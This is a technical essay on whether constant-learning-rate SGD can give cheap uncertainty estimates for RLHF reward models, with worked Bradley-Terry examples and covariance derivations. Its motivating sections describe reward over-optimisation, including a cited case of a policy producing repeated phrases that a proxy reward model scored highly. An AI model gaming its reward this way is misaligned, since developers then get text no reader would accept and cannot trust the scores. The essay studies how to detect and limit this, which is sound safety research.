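# Can constant-learning-rate SGD supply cheap uncertainty estimates for reward models?

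## Why a reward model needs an uncertainty estimate

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's response to a prompt. To train it, developers have people read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, then adjust the network until the preferred response tends to get the higher score. They then train a language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can compare only a limited number of responses, but the policy can produce almost any text, including text unlike anything they compared.

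An uncertainty estimate for each score might show where the reward model is less trustworthy. Developers usually get one by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree (an ensemble), or by fitting a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights (a Laplace approximation), but both methods take extra computation. Ordinary training might supply an estimate with less. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the network's weights in small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples called a minibatch. If the learning rate, which scales these steps, stays constant, the weights keep changing. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed that under certain assumptions the weights SGD visits resemble draws from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution that describes how uncertain the weights remain given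 the data.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training seeks the weights θ that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising a loss L(θ), the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all N comparisons, where y⁺ is the response the person chose.

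For example, suppose a reward model has only two weights and computes the reward as θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂, where f₁ measures how completely a response answers the question and f₂ measures how formal its wording is. It is trained on 10,000 comparisons. In 9,900 of them, the two responses differ by one unit of completeness and are equally formal. In the other 100, they differ by one unit of formality and are equally complete. People choose the more complete response 73% of the time in the first group, and the more formal response 73% of the time in the second. Training then sets both weights to 1, although the first is estimated from 99 times as many comparisons as the second.

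### How a policy exploits the reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the one with the highest reward becomes the output. A larger n means stronger selection, and researchers measure its strength by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the original policy. For best-of-n the usual formula is

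KL = log n − (n−1)/n,

in units called nats. The formula has a short derivation. Let u be the fraction of the original policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. Under the original policy u is uniform between 0 and 1, and under best-of-n its density is n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density, taken over the selected responses, is log n − (n−1)/n. At n = 12,500, the largest value that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, could afford, it comes to about 8.4 nats.

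The formula is only an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a policy with two equally likely responses, which can never move more than log 2 (about 0.69 nats) from where it started, however large n becomes. The paper also shows that the bound is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that the n samples rarely contain a duplicate.

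Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually to maximize the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy π₀. The optimal policy π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/λ), so an error in the reward changes a response's relative probability exponentially. With λ = 0.5, a response whose reward is too high by 2 becomes about 55 times (e⁴) too likely relative to a response scored correctly.

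### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. Measuring this with people is expensive because it takes fresh human judgements at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, a tenth of which they kept for validation. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised policies against these proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

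The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further selection lowers the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results at n = 60,000.

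*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a policy's output after long training against a proxy reward model. The prompt asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community, and the policy answered with a string of repeated phrases about ensuring "compliance", "integrity" and "quality". The proxy scored this answer 7.1, and the gold model scored it −0.9. The two models use different scales, so the gap of 8 does not by itself measure the proxy's error, but the training was rewarding text that no reader would accept.

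Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, selecting for high proxy scores would partly select responses whose noise happened to be positive. The gold score would still rise, but only by Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)) times as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the observed decline mainly to responses moving outside the range of the training data, where the relation between proxy and gold no longer holds.

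More comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the achievable gain in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. The amount of optimisation the data can support, measured in KL divergence, therefore grows with log M, so doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. The measured peaks fit √log M very well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. But log M fits that proxy's peaks almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

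The KL penalty does not solve the problem either. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping training early (they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings). A KL penalty penalizes a move towards better answers as much as a move towards repeated phrases if both are equally improbable under the original policy. An uncertainty estimate could distinguish the two, and training could then lower the reward only for responses whose scores are uncertain.

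### Uncertainty, disagreement and shared error

A reward can be uncertain for different reasons, and spread in the weights reflects only some of them. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, separated epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and does not shrink. Epistemic uncertainty exists because many settings of the weights fit the same comparisons but score new text differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) demonstrates this directly with ten reward models that shared an architecture and training data but gave different scores to the same responses.

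Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the annotators, who usually agree with each other 60 to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Some reward models estimate it directly. Those in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) output a mean and a standard deviation for each response, and learn from datasets in which several people judged every pair. The plain Bradley-Terry model doesn't output a standard deviation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, points out that this model assigns all the randomness to the person's choice and treats the reward as a fixed number. Any uncertainty about that number is then epistemic, which is the kind constant SGD is supposed to measure. The difference matters in use because aleatoric uncertainty can be harmless. People may split evenly over two good answers, and a policy loses nothing by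 giving either of them.

Neither kind covers an error that every model of the same type makes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave an example of a long-winded reply that did not answer the question but that every member of their ensemble scored as good. All the members had learned the same error from the same data, so their scores agreed. A gap between what annotators choose and what people want has the same effect, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that experiments with a gold model leave out this gap.

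### From spread in weights to spread in reward

Many different weights can fit the data, and Bayesian statistics describes them with a probability distribution. It multiplies a prior p(θ), which describes how plausible the weights θ are before any data arrive, by the probability of the recorded choices given θ. Rescaling the product to sum to one gives the posterior p(θ | data). If the loss L also includes the prior's contribution, divided by N, the posterior is proportional to e^(−N·L(θ)), so weights with a slightly higher loss are much less probable when N is large.

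Two matrices describe what happens near the minimum of the loss, θ*.

- The Hessian A is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. Where the loss curves steeply, the comparisons fix the weights firmly. Where it is nearly flat, they hardly constrain them, and that direction is poorly measured. Close to θ* the posterior is roughly a Gaussian with covariance (NA)⁻¹.
- The gradient-noise covariance C is the covariance, across single comparisons, of the gradient of the loss at θ*. It measures how much the comparisons disagree about which way to move the weights. A minibatch of S comparisons averages some of this out and leaves noise with covariance C/S.

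A and C are both easy to calculate in the two-weight Bradley-Terry model. A comparison with predicted probability p contributes p(1−p) times the squared feature difference to the Hessian. Here p(1−p) = 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.2. Averaged over all 10,000 comparisons, A has 0.2 on the diagonal for completeness, 0.002 for formality, and zeros elsewhere. With a prior too broad to matter, the posterior variances are 1/(10,000 × 0.2) = 0.0005 and 1/(10,000 × 0.002) = 0.05. C equals A here, as it does whenever the fitted probabilities match the way people really choose. A single gradient is the difference between the actual choice (1 or 0) and p, times the feature difference, and the variance of that choice is p(1−p).

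What a policy responds to is the reward, so the spread in the weights has to become a spread in the reward. Let g be the gradient of r(x, y) with respect to the weights at θ*. For weights near θ*, the reward is approximately r*(x, y) + gᵀ(θ − θ*), where r* is the reward at θ*. If the weights scatter around θ* with covariance Σ, it follows that

Var[r(x, y)] ≈ gᵀΣg.

Yang and colleagues used this formula with a posterior covariance. For constant SGD, Σ is the covariance of the weights that the algorithm visits. Even for a network with billions of weights, one can avoid storing Σ by saving a few dozen sets of weights, scoring the response with each, and taking the variance of the scores. The formula gives this variance, which is large when the reward depends strongly on weights that vary widely.

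In the two-weight model, the gradient g is (f₁, f₂). A response with 4 units of completeness and no formality has a reward of 4, and so does a response with 1 unit of completeness and 3 of formality. Under the posterior, the first reward has a variance of 16 × 0.0005 = 0.008, or a standard deviation of 0.09. The second has a variance of 0.0005 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, or a standard deviation of 0.67. The second reward is therefore over seven times as uncertain as the first, measured by standard deviation, which the rewards alone don't show.

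The same example shows how shared error limits the uncertainty estimate. Suppose people like formal wording up to 2 units and dislike it beyond that. A reward that is linear in formality can't rise and then fall, so it overrates the second response. A million comparisons in the same proportions would shrink the standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.067, but the reward would still overrate that response.

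### Why only differences count

The Bradley-Terry probability depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Adding any amount c(x) to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so the comparisons contain no information about c(x). This doesn't affect best-of-n, which only ranks responses to the same prompt, but it can make an uncertainty estimate useless.

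We can add a third weight b to the small model, a constant that enters every reward, with a prior variance of 1. The data don't affect b, so its posterior variance remains 1. The standard deviations of the two raw rewards are now √1.008 = 1.00 and √1.45 = 1.20. Their ratio has fallen from more than seven to 1.2 because most of the variance in both rewards now comes from b, which has no effect on any choice. In a single run of SGD without a prior term, b would not move, since its gradient is always zero. In a deep network, though, changes in the other weights can raise or lower the rewards of all the responses to a prompt together.

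One remedy is to estimate the variance of the difference in reward between a response y and a reference response y₀ to the same prompt. This is computed as hᵀΣh, where h is the gradient of r(x, y) minus the gradient of r(x, y₀). Another is to centre the rewards by subtracting, for each set of weights, the mean reward over a fixed set of responses to that prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with the problem during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair. *RewardUQ* adopts the same term and warns that people often overlook this step and get inflated standard deviations. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the original policy's average reward was zero. That removes one constant per model, but not a constant that varies from prompt to prompt.

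### The proposal as five premises

The proposal is to train a reward model with SGD at a constant learning rate, save the weights at intervals late in the run, and use the variance of the saved models' centred scores as the uncertainty estimate. This can protect against over-optimisation only if five conditions hold, and the analysis by Mandt and colleagues concerns the first two.

1. **Constant SGD settles into a distribution.** After enough steps the weights must fluctuate around a minimum with a stable mean and a stable covariance Σ. This is the stationary distribution.

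2. **That distribution resembles the posterior.** Σ has to be wide where the comparisons say little. In the two-weight model, the variance for formality should be about 100 times the variance for completeness. The match is far from obvious, because the noise that moves the weights has covariance C/S, and C is smallest in exactly the direction where the spread should be largest.

3. **A fine-tuned reward model reaches it cheaply.** Reward models start from a pretrained language model, and their training is short. Aouad and colleagues did use a constant learning rate, but their largest run made one pass over 300,000 comparisons in batches of 600, which is 500 updates. They also used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight and so need not produce the same distribution as plain SGD. Any saving is in training, too: scoring a response with twenty saved sets of weights still takes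 twenty passes through the network.

4. **The spread is large where the reward model errs.** *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states a version of this openly as an assumption, namely that some function of the uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. There is reason for doubt. In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was at most 0.36.

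5. **This stays true under optimisation.** An estimate can track errors well on ordinary responses and fail on the ones a policy finds. Once training subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, the highest-scoring responses are those with a high reward and a low estimated uncertainty, and these include any response for which both numbers are wrong.

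## What constant-learning-rate SGD samples from

Mandt and colleagues derived the stationary distribution of constant-learning-rate SGD from four assumptions about the region around a minimum. Their result supports the proposal's first premise, that the weights settle into a distribution, but counts against the premise that this distribution resembles the posterior. In a model that fits the data well, plain SGD spreads the weights equally in every direction, whereas the posterior is widest in the directions that the comparisons barely constrain.

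### From noisy steps to a Gaussian

Each step of constant SGD changes the weights by −εĝ, where ε is the learning rate and ĝ is the minibatch gradient. Mandt and colleagues assume the following about the steps near a minimum θ*.

1. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus Gaussian noise with covariance C/S. The central limit theorem makes this reasonable when S is large.
2. C is the same throughout the region that the weights visit.
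3. The steps are small enough for a continuous path to approximate them.
4. The loss in this region is quadratic, L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀA(θ − θ*), and it curves upwards in every direction.

The weights then follow an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for a particle on a spring that random collisions keep pushing around:

dθ = −εA(θ − θ*) dt + (ε/√S) B dW,

where W is Brownian motion and BBᵀ = C. The first term pulls the weights back towards θ* and the second pushes them in random directions. After a long run their distribution is a Gaussian centred on θ*.

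We can find its covariance Σ without stochastic calculus. One step of SGD multiplies the deviation θ − θ* by (I − εA) and adds noise with covariance ε²C/S. In a stationary distribution the covariance is the same before and after the step, so

Σ = (I − εA)Σ(I − εA) + (ε²/S)C.

Multiplying this out and dividing by ε leaves ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S)C + εAΣA. The last term comes from the finite size of the steps and is negligible when ε is small, which gives the equation of Mandt and colleagues:

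ΣA + AΣ = (ε/S)C.

For a single weight with curvature a and gradient-noise variance c, the variance is εc/(2Sa), so the distribution widens with more gradient noise and narrows with more curvature.

Mandt and colleagues' argument was partly heuristic. Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* that the path of the weights converges to an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process as the dataset grows, even if the model is wrong. But their proof keeps the number of weights fixed as the dataset grows, and a reward model usually has far more weights than comparisons. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026) derived the same covariance equation in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, but they explicitly don't claim that SGD on a non-quadratic loss has a stationary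 distribution.

An online tutorial, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, shows what can happen when the loss isn't quadratic. It fits a mixture of two overlapping bell curves, a model in which some changes to the weights barely affect the predictions. The loss is lowest at a mixing proportion of 0.49, but the proportions that SGD visited averaged 0.31. The Gaussian theory would have centred them on 0.49. (The exact posterior had a mean of 0.34, so SGD was closer to the posterior here than the theory would suggest.)

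### Choosing the learning rate

Since Σ is proportional to ε, a higher learning rate gives a wider distribution. Mandt and colleagues chose the ε that brings this distribution, q, closest to the posterior, f, as measured by KL divergence. Both are Gaussians centred on θ*, and the posterior has covariance A⁻¹/N, so with D weights

KL(q‖f) = ½[N·Tr(AΣ) − log|NA| − log|Σ| − D].

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = (ε/2S)·Tr C. The term log|Σ| depends on the learning rate only through D·log ε. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero then gives their Theorem 1:

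ε* = 2SD/(N·Tr C).

In the two-weight reward model, D = 2, N = 10,000 and the trace of C is 0.2 + 0.002 = 0.202, so ε* = 0.00198·S. With minibatches of 100 comparisons, the best learning rate is 0.198.

Momentum, the learning rate and the minibatch size each scale Σ without changing its shape. In SGD with momentum, each update includes a fraction 1 − μ of the previous update, and the covariance equation becomes ΣA + AΣ = (ε/μS)C. The usual fraction of 0.9 corresponds to μ = 0.1, which makes every variance ten times larger. Dividing the learning rate by ten cancels this increase. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman point out that the minibatch size also only rescales the noise.

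### Equal spread in every direction

The shape of Σ depends on how C relates to A. The two matrices are equal in the two-weight model, and in any other model that assigns probabilities to data, as long as those probabilities are correct. The gradient of −log p then averages to zero over data drawn from p, and differentiating that statement shows that the average Hessian equals the covariance of the gradient. If we put C = A into the covariance equation, the solution is

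Σ = (ε/2S)·I.

The variance of the SGD iterates is the same in every direction in weight space. In a poorly measured direction, the loss curves gently, so the pull back towards θ* is weak, but the gradient noise is weaker by the same factor and the two effects cancel. The posterior, by contrast, has covariance A⁻¹/N, so its variance is larger in directions with lower curvature.

In the two-weight model, the posterior standard deviations are 0.022 for completeness and 0.224 for formality. Constant SGD at its best learning rate gives 0.031 for both.

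We can see the effect on rewards by comparing two responses with the same reference response. An ordinary response has five more units of completeness than the reference and the same formality, so their features differ by (5, 0). An unusual response differs from the reference by (1, 5), mostly in formality, for which there are only 100 comparisons.

| | Ordinary response (5, 0) | Unusual response (1, 5) |
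|---|---|---|
| Reward above the reference | 5 | 6 |
| Standard deviation, posterior | 0.11 | 1.12 |
| Standard deviation, constant SGD | 0.157 | 0.160 |

The unusual response is ten times as uncertain as the ordinary one under the posterior, but their uncertainties differ by only 2% under constant SGD. Suppose we subtract two standard deviations from each reward and choose the response with the higher result. We would choose the ordinary response if we used the posterior's standard deviations (4.8 against 3.8), but the unusual one if we used those from constant SGD (5.7 against 4.7). We would also choose the unusual response with no penalty.

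The small difference that remains comes from the length of h, the difference between the two responses' reward gradients. The lengths here are 5 and 5.1, and when Σ is proportional to the identity, the standard deviation of a reward difference is √(ε/2S) times this length. The length may be informative in a deep network, because some responses' rewards are more sensitive to the weights overall. But one could calculate it from the gradients of a single trained model, without saving any weights from the SGD run. It also contains no information about which directions the comparisons have measured.

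Changing the learning rate can't help. Mandt and colleagues also derived the rate that minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(f‖q), which penalises SGD more heavily for being too narrow where the posterior is wide. For the two-weight model, this rate is about 25 times higher. Both weights then have a standard deviation of 0.159, and the two reward differences have standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.81. The figure for the unusual response is more realistic, but the figure for the ordinary one is seven times too large.

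The tutorial derives the equal spread correctly apart from a factor of the learning rate, then calls the result a posterior at "temperature" T = ε/(2S), meaning a distribution proportional to e^(−L/T). That distribution has covariance T·A⁻¹, which equals T·I only if the loss curves equally in all directions. The mismatch is easy to miss in the tutorial's first example, a bell curve with an unknown mean and width, because the two curvatures differ only by a factor of two and SGD looks like an excellent sampler.

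Whether C is close to A in real networks is partly an empirical question, and Kühn and Rosenow (2023) reviewed the evidence in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Zhang and colleagues found a close match in an image-recognition network and a reasonably good one in a transformer, the type of network that language models use. Thomas and colleagues found the matrices roughly proportional but not equal. Proportionality is enough for equal spread, since a constant factor in C only rescales Σ. None of these tests involved a reward model, so equal spread remains a prediction there.

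### What it takes to restore the shape

Mandt and colleagues also considered SGD with a preconditioner, a matrix P that replaces the single learning rate. Each step is then −Pĝ, and the covariance equation becomes

PAΣ + ΣAP = (1/S)·PCP.

If the preconditioner is P = (2S/N)·C⁻¹, then Σ = A⁻¹/N solves the equation. Preconditioning with the inverse of the gradient-noise covariance C therefore makes SGD sample the exact posterior, provided the four assumptions hold (the paper's Theorem 2 and Corollary 4). With this preconditioner, SGD takes larger steps in poorly measured directions, which widens the distribution there.

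However, when C = A, the solution of the preconditioned equation is Σ = P/(2S), so the covariance of the weights is the rescaled preconditioner. Someone who wants SGD to sample a distribution with the posterior's shape must therefore supply a matrix that already has that shape. A Laplace approximation needs essentially the same matrix, and anyone who has it can compute hᵀA⁻¹h/N directly, without sampling.

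The matrix is also too large. Mandt and colleagues call full preconditioning impractical in many real applications because the resources it needs grow with the square of the number of weights, D. For 10 million trainable weights, the matrix has 10¹⁴ entries, which take up 400 terabytes at four bytes each. *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Wang, Ding and Huggins, 2026) proposes a tuning procedure that estimates both A and C from a subsample of the data. This procedure also needs memory proportional to D², and a one-off computation proportional to D³. The paper recommends it for models with a low or moderate number of weights.

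Using only the diagonal of C takes less computation and gives each weight its own learning rate of 2S/(N·C_kk). In the two-weight model this recovers the posterior exactly, but only because each weight lies along one eigenvector of the Hessian. If we described the same responses by (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and (f₁ − f₂)/√2, both diagonal entries of C would be 0.101, and both weights would get the same learning rate, as in plain SGD. The poorly measured direction would then be a combination of the two weights, which a diagonal matrix can't single out.

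Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers for language models, divide each weight's step by a running root-mean-square of its gradients. Near a minimum, this resembles preconditioning with the inverse square root of the diagonal of C, a case for which Mandt and colleagues also derived the best learning rate. With the original two features, the standard deviations become 0.030 and 0.095 for the weights, and 0.15 and 0.48 for the two reward differences. The unusual response is about three times as uncertain as the ordinary one, compared with ten times under the posterior. With the rotated features, this threefold difference disappears too.

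### How close the match was in practice

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three small datasets. They used linear regression to predict wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and a property of protein structures (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression to classify skin (245,057 examples, 3 features). They ran SGD at the best learning rate and found that the covariance of the weights agreed very well with the solution of their equation.

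The agreement with the posterior was much worse, as measured by fitting a Gaussian to the weights and calculating its KL divergence from a Laplace approximation of the posterior. For comparison, the divergence in the two-weight model is 1.6 nats.

| KL divergence from the posterior (nats) | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant SGD | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| With diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
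| With full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

Black-box variational inference, a standard method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior, did worse than constant SGD on two of the datasets. This supports the paper's claim that constant SGD is competitive with other approximations that need little compute. But the full preconditioner reduced the divergence by a factor of 27 on the wine data and by more than 500 on the protein data, while the diagonal one helped only modestly on those two and made the match worse on the skin data. Mandt and colleagues concluded that the preconditioning matrix matters most.

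The skin result is the most encouraging for reward models because the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression on differences between responses. However, the skin model had only three weights, so there were few directions in which the spread could be wrong.

### When the model is wrong

People don't choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so C differs from A. Suppose the model predicts that people will choose one response 99% of the time, but they choose it only 95% of the time because they occasionally misread. The comparison contributes 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, times the squared feature difference to A. It contributes 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.99², or about 0.05, times the same squared difference to C, so the gradients are about five times as noisy as the curvature implies.

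This changes what a good uncertainty estimate should be. Imagine collecting a fresh set of N comparisons and training again. The average gradient at the best possible weights would vary from one dataset to the next with covariance C/N, and the trained weights would shift by about −A⁻¹ times that gradient. Their covariance over many such datasets is therefore

A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N,

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. It equals the posterior covariance when C = A. Otherwise the posterior ignores the extra noise, since A⁻¹/N doesn't contain C.

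Wang and colleagues prefer the sandwich covariance as a target for this reason. They add that some losses don't correspond to any probability model, so no data could make the model correct and A⁻¹/N has no clear justification. This may apply to reward models trained with extra loss terms, such as the centring penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also measured calibration error, where zero is perfect, in a simulated regression with 50 weights, uneven noise and 1% outliers. The exact posterior scored 0.418 and a Gaussian with the sandwich covariance scored 0.156, although a posterior sampled with NUTS, a standard algorithm, scored 0.195, much closer to the sandwich result.

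The sandwich describes only how much the trained weights would vary around the model's best possible weights. Like the posterior, it leaves out errors that more data would not correct, such as the two-weight model overrating very formal responses.

Constant SGD does respond to the extra gradient noise. When A and C share the same eigenvectors, Σ = (ε/2S)·A⁻¹C, so if the gradient variance in one direction is four times what the curvature implies, the standard deviation of the weights in that direction doubles. But the sandwich covariance has another factor of A⁻¹, which widens it in poorly measured directions. Preconditioning with (2S/N)·A⁻¹ gives the sandwich covariance exactly and takes the same amount of computation as before.

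### Averaging the weights

Averaging the weights supplies the missing factor without storing a matrix. When T is large, the average over T steps has covariance of approximately A⁻¹CA⁻¹/(ST). This is because SGD moves slowly in poorly measured directions, so deviations there last for many steps and remain in the average, while deviations in well-measured directions cancel out. Mandt and colleagues proposed averaging over one pass through the data, T = N/S, which makes this covariance equal to the sandwich and, if C = A, to the posterior covariance. Each pass would then produce one posterior sample.

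Negrea and colleagues call this conclusion erroneous, because terms that Mandt and colleagues treated as small are not small over a single pass. The two-weight model shows the size of the problem. If C = A, the exact variance of the average in a direction with curvature λ is the posterior variance times

1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x, where x = ελT.

At the best learning rate, x is 3.96 for completeness and 0.04 for formality, so the average over one pass has 75% of the posterior variance for completeness but only 2% for formality. The standard deviations of the two reward differences are 0.10 and 0.16, so the unusual response still looks almost safe. To reach 90% of the posterior variance for formality, x must be 10, which takes about 250 passes per sample, and one would also have to scale up the deviations because longer averages vary less.

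A higher learning rate ε shortens the averaging, but SGD diverges if ε exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. Mandt and colleagues therefore require N to be much larger than S times the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Averaging worked in their own test, but that test used artificial data with ten independent features of equal variance, which makes the ratio close to 1.

### Shuffled data and directions without noise

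The theory so far assumes that SGD draws each minibatch independently. Most training code instead reshuffles the dataset before each full pass, or epoch. Kühn and Rosenow showed that this matters most in poorly measured directions. Every comparison appears exactly once per epoch, so the noise over an epoch adds up to zero if the weights barely move. A push in one direction early in the epoch therefore makes a push in the opposite direction more likely later.

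In directions with high curvature, the effect of the early push decays before the later one arrives, so the variance is close to the usual prediction. The pushes cancel almost completely in directions with low curvature, where Kühn and Rosenow found that the variance is proportional to the Hessian eigenvalue. The weights therefore vary least in the directions that the data constrain least, where the posterior variance is largest.

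In the two-weight model, minibatches of 100 give 100 steps per epoch. A push to the completeness weight fades in about 25 steps, which is less than an epoch, while a push to the formality weight takes about 2,500 steps, or 25 epochs. Kühn and Rosenow's formula for the noise gives standard deviations of about 0.025 for completeness and 0.0036 for formality. The standard deviations of the reward differences are 0.13 for the ordinary response and 0.03 for the unusual one, so shuffling makes the unusual response look about four times as certain as the ordinary one.

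Kühn and Rosenow's experiments support their theory. In LeNet, a small image-recognition network, they examined the 5,000 directions with the largest Hessian eigenvalues. Their variance prediction implied loss fluctuations 62% smaller than equal variance in all directions would. An earlier study by Feng and Tu had also found more variance in directions of higher curvature, although Kühn and Rosenow attribute part of that result to how the study chose its directions. Drawing each minibatch independently takes almost no extra computation, but it only restores equal variance.

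In a large reward model, many directions in weight space may also have no gradient noise at all. C is built from N gradients, so its rank is at most N. With 10 million trainable weights and 100,000 comparisons, at least 99% of directions receive no noise near the minimum. SGD doesn't explore these directions, so the saved weights don't vary along them. The comparisons give no information about these directions, so only the prior limits the posterior's spread there. Mandt and colleagues assume that C has full rank, and suggest adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise to the gradients when it doesn't.

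## What Langevin noise adds

Plain SGD has too little noise in poorly measured directions, and none in directions that no comparison affects. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Welling and Teh (2011) proposed adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every weight at every step. This algorithm, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), needs no matrix and hardly more computation per step than SGD. In the two-weight model, it recovers the contrast between the ordinary and the unusual response, which constant-learning-rate SGD misses. However, the minibatch noise remains, and making it negligible requires small steps and therefore long runs.

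### Noise of the right size

One step of SGLD is

θ ← θ − εĝ + √(2ε/N)·ξ,

where ξ contains an independent standard Gaussian number for each weight. (Welling and Teh apply their step to the sum of the losses instead of the average, so their step size equals 2ε/N in this notation.)

The factor 2ε/N is chosen so that the variance of the weights matches the posterior variance. Suppose first that ĝ is the exact gradient. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the deviation from θ* by 1 − ελ, which lowers its variance v by about 2ελv. The injected noise then raises the variance by 2ε/N. These two changes balance at v = 1/(Nλ), which is the posterior variance. The injected noise is equally strong in every direction, but the pull back towards θ* is weaker where λ is smaller, so the weights vary most in the directions that the comparisons constrain least.

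This also works in directions without gradient noise. If only a prior with variance 1 constrains a weight, the loss has curvature 1/N in that direction, and SGLD spreads the weight until its variance is 1.

With minibatches, each step also adds gradient noise with covariance ε²C/S. The variance of the injected noise is proportional to ε rather than ε², so the minibatch noise matters less as the steps shrink. Welling and Teh therefore let the learning rate fall towards zero, slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. The algorithm behaves like SGD early in the run and samples the posterior later. *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (2014) proved that averages over such a run, weighted by step size, converge to the posterior averages.

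However, smaller steps take longer to cross the posterior, so the sampler slows down as it runs. In *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015) find that the error after K steps shrinks at best as K^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore takes at least eight times as many steps, compared with four times as many samples if they were independent.

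In Welling and Teh's test on a model with two parameters and 100 data points, SGLD estimated the posterior very accurately, including a second peak, but the run made 10,000 passes through the data. In their logistic regression with 123 features and 32,561 examples, test accuracy settled in less than one pass. The second result may understate the computation needed to estimate uncertainty, because accuracy depends mostly on where the weights are centred and could settle long before their spread does.

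### The covariance at a constant learning rate

In practice, most people stop shrinking the learning rate at some point or never shrink it at all. Wang and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a fixed step size converges much faster. The weights then settle into a stationary distribution, and its covariance follows from the same balance as for SGD, with one more source of noise:

Σ = (I − εA)Σ(I − εA) + (ε²/S)C + (2ε/N)I.

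Multiplying out, dividing by ε and dropping the term that comes from the finite size of the steps gives

ΣA + AΣ = (2/N)I + (ε/S)C.

If A and C share their eigenvectors, the solution is

Σ = A⁻¹/N + (ε/2S)·A⁻¹C.

When C = A, this is the posterior covariance plus (ε/2S)·I, which is the covariance of constant SGD. Mandt and colleagues give an equation of the same form and conclude that SGLD generally overestimates the posterior covariance. The minibatch term in their equation is correct if ε is the learning rate on the average loss, as it is here, but not if ε is the step size in their own update rule.

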